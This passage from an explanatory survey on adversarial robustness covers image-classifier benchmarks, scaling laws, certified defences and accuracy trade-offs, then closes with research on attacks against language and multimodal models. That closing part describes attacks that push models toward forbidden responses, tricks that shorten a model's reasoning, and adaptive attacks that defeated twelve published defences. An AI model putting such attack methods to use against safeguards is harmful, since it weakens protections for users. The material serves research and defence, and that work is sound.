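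A larger β puts more emphasis on giving both images the same answer.

The robustness gained from adversarial training doesn't depend on secrecy. Madry and colleagues reported that their network had 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full access. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published models with AutoAttack, now lists it at 44.04%. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure by less than two points, whereas adaptive attacks completely broke most of the gradient-hiding defences in the 2018 survey. Adversarially trained networks also resist query and transfer attacks much better than ordinary ones, as an earlier section described.

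### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table shows RobustBench results as of April 2026, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. All the networks are WideResNets, a wider version of the standard ResNet. The two numbers in each name give the depth and width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0% |
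| 2018 | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The four rows for the 70-16 network show how much of the progress came from data. Extra photographs added almost 9 points of robust accuracy, and good synthetic images added more than 13. A much smaller network, PreActResNet-18, reached 58.50% with 100 million synthetic images, slightly more than the 70-16 network did without extra data.

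These results fit Schmidt and colleagues' suspicion that CIFAR-10 has too little training data. The 2021 and 2023 results used image generators trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. The generators added no new photographs, but they gave the network far more variations to train on.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on different proportions of real and synthetic images. With real images alone, its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85%. With 90% synthetic images, it was 73.77%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

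Their largest transformer, trained for longer, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. This is higher than the top result on RobustBench, but the inventors measured it themselves, and the April 2026 leaderboard doesn't include it. The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024, so it may be missing other recent work.

Of the 98 defended models on the list, only four have lost more than one percentage point of robust accuracy to an attack stronger than the standard AutoAttack run. All four have unusual components that can interfere with gradients. MeanSparse, for example, takes an adversarially trained network and adds a step that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record, but fell to 73.10% under an attack that approximated the gradient of the added step. The small number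 of corrections is encouraging, but RobustBench restricts entries to keep out defences that only defeat gradient attacks, and few people may have tried hard to break the lower-ranked models.

Robust accuracy on harder datasets has risen similarly, from a lower starting point. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 had a robust accuracy of about 29%. By 2023, a large vision transformer had reached almost 60%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports about 71%, 11.4 points above the previous record, for a still larger transformer trained on more than a billion web images. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, the top model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

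### How far scale could go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the remaining failures on CIFAR-10 were only a matter of scale. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted formulas to the results. The simplest has this form:

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + floor

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the floor remains. Better synthetic images lower both the floor and B. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on two datasets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

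It showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their amount of training data. With the same amount of computing as the 2023 record, a network less than a third of the size scored about one percentage point higher. Using more computing produced the 73.71% at the top of the leaderboard.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The record network required a little over 10²¹. These estimates are extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could require a very different amount of computation.

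### When the picture really changes

To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three people and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 44%. If people would also recognise every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted limit.

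The researchers judged that 727 of the altered images no longer showed their original class. This is 28% of the images that fooled the network and about 7% of the whole test set. Some had become too vague to recognise. In 39% of the 727, the network's wrong label matched what most of the people saw, such as a bird where the original had shown a different animal.

Attacks on an ordinary network can exploit patterns that people don't see. A robust network has largely stopped responding to those patterns, so an attack on it has to alter visible shapes. In images as small as CIFAR-10's, changing every colour value by 8 steps is sometimes enough to turn one animal into another.

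If an attack alters a picture of a horse so much that people see a deer, the network isn't wrong to call it a deer. Excluding the 727 images whose class changed in this way, the record network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. It still fails on 1,902 images that people could recognise, so changes of class explain only a minority of its errors.

The human figures are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and they didn't classify altered versions of the other 7,371 images. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them. The close match with the predicted limit may be partly luck.

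### A guarantee against every change

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular image within a stated distance can alter the network's answer, regardless of the attacker's method or computing power. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that have such a proof. Certified accuracy sets a lower limit on E, the share of inputs safe from any attacker, whereas an attack can only lower the upper limit.

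Randomised smoothing produces certificates for networks of any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. The defender adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer on at least a share p of noisy copies, where p is above one half, no L2 change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

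radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse bell-curve function from the section on geometry. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the network gives the same answer for 99% of copies, the radius rises to 1.16.

The proof uses the same worst case as the geometric theorems. Changing the image moves the centre of the noise, which loses the most votes when a flat boundary separates the copies the network gets right from the others. A change of length r can then reduce the winning share from p to no less than:

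Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

For the image with p = 90%, a change of 0.5 leaves the original answer with at least 61% of the votes, so the answer doesn't change. That minimum falls to one half at a change of 0.64.

The defender can only estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy of the image gets the most common label, by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the guarantee covers a radius of only about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Increasing σ extends the guarantee but also makes the images harder to recognise.

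On ImageNet, their method certified 49% of images against L2 changes of up to 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, and then passing it to an ordinary classifier. Earlier defences that cleaned images had failed, but this proof covers the whole system, including the cleaning step.

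Certified accuracy in L2 can't be compared directly with the L∞ results. An attacker who moves every colour value of an ImageNet photograph by the usual 4 steps out of 255 makes an L2 change of about 6. A guarantee that holds up to an L2 change of 0.5 covers such an attack only if each value moves by at most a third of a step. For CIFAR-10, the L∞ budget of 8/255 allows L2 changes of up to 1.74.

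Other methods certify L∞ changes directly. They calculate, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values each neuron can reach for any change within the budget. If the correct class still scores higher than all the others in the worst case, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. RobustBench includes one small network from 2020 that was certified this way. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%.

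For this network, E and W (the share of inputs safe from efficient white-box attackers) must both lie between those two numbers, so the difficulty of finding adversarial examples protects at most 0.4% of images. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. By 2023, Thomas Altstidl and colleagues had raised the record for certified accuracy at this budget to about 42%, more than 30 percentage points below the best results under attack. The most robust networks on the leaderboard have no such certificate, so their E could be anywhere up to their measured accuracy under attack.

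### The cost in accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on unaltered images without comparing it to that of a similar ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models averaged 87.49% on unaltered images, 12 points below the best ordinary model of any kind and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, all 30 robust models could be compared with ordinary networks of exactly the same design, and their accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average.

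The averages include many old and weak models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, about six points below the best ordinary result of 99.5%. Many robust models were also trained on synthetic images that their matched ordinary models lacked, so the comparison may understate how much accuracy robust training loses. Across the collection, Bunzel found only two robust models that did better than their matched ordinary models, both by less than half a point.

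Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that it is unavoidable in a task they constructed. In that task, one strong feature, which the attacker can't change, gives the right class 95% of the time. Many faint features together are almost always right, but the attacker can make them look exactly like those of the other class.

An attacked input from class A then usually looks like an unaltered input from class B whose strong feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of the unaltered data. Any classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it must follow the faint features on the rest. Under attack, it is therefore right at most 19% of the time (a fifth of 95%). A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

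Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust, because they had measured wide gaps between the classes in CIFAR-10. They blamed the training methods for not finding such a classifier.

The dispute depends on whether an attacked photograph could really belong to another class, as an attacked input in the constructed task could. Most couldn't, since people still recognise them. But the distance between collected photographs doesn't fully settle the question, because the 727 altered images show that a change of 8 steps can make an image look like a deer even when it is far from every deer in the dataset.

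Bartoldson and colleagues also found early signs that the attacks used in training create such images. A network trained to keep labeling them as horses learns some wrong labels, which could reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. This part of the loss of accuracy would come from how the task is defined, and adjusting the perturbation budget to each image might remove it.

Recent results suggest that much of the loss of accuracy on unaltered images is avoidable. Between 2018 and 2024, the leading CIFAR-10 networks gained more than six points on unaltered images and almost 30 points under attack. The transformer by Wu and colleagues is more accurate on unaltered images than the undefended WideResNet on the leaderboard. When they increased β, the weight on robustness in the TRADES loss, from 3 to 6, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly,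 from 71.31% to 70.69%. However, no robust model is yet as accurate on unaltered images as the best ordinary networks.

### Changes the network never trained on

A network trained against one kind of change may be defenceless against another. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 sees changes of up to 8 steps in each colour value during training. A change with an L2 size of 0.5 is well within that limit when spread evenly over all 3,072 values, because it moves each by only about 2 steps. But a change of the same L2 size concentrated on one value moves it by 127 steps, far more than any change used in training.

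In 2020, Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter tested this with the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes and so favours large changes to a few values. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks classified about half of images correctly under those attacks, but only about one in six under L1 attacks. Training against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together gave 47% accuracy, even when the attacker could choose the most effective of the three for each image. The L∞ leaderboard can't reveal this weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of its models against attacks in all three norms and reports worst-case failures that the usual test had missed.

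Robustness carries over even less reliably to changes that no norm describes well. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study of existing vision models, found that adversarial training helped a ResNet-50 handle changes in structure but not colour. Across the models studied, a tenfold increase in training data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on much more data. The attacks included pictures in unfamiliar styles, so the results concern broad changes in appearance more than the small worst-case changes that define E and W.

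### Language and multimodal models

Robustness is harder to define for a language model because an attacker can usually send any text, not just a slightly altered input. Researchers therefore count how often attacks produce a forbidden or wrong response. These results still help show whether larger models are less vulnerable.

Making a language model larger doesn't seem to be enough to protect it from adversarial examples. In a 2025 conference paper, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at the research organisation FAR AI compared models of widely varying sizes and found that, without explicit safety training, larger ones weren't consistently more robust. Larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but each example took more computation. In every model they studied, an attacker gained more from extra computing power than a defender did, though the trend suggested that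 this might eventually reverse for very large models.

Models that also accept images have a second point of attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to alter pictures that accompanied questions to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama answered fewer questions correctly about unaltered pictures, but it lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the changes were large. Good results on an ordinary benchmark therefore don't imply robustness. The study compared only two models, which differ in both design and training, so it couldn't isolate the cause. A stronger attack might also change which model loses less accuracy.

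A newer idea is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. In many of their tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation on each answer, without adversarial training. Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous about whether a request was allowed. Some attacks worked by getting the model to reason less.

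Tong Wu, Chong Xiang and colleagues found similar gains in smaller open models later that year, but they questioned the tests' assumption that an attacker could affect only the final answer and couldn't see or exploit the reasoning. When the intermediate steps counted as part of the output, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each additional step could reveal or produce something harmful. So the benefit of extra computation depended partly on keeping the reasoning hidden.

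None of these methods has yet made language models as stably robust as adversarially trained image classifiers. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks had defeated 12 recently published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.
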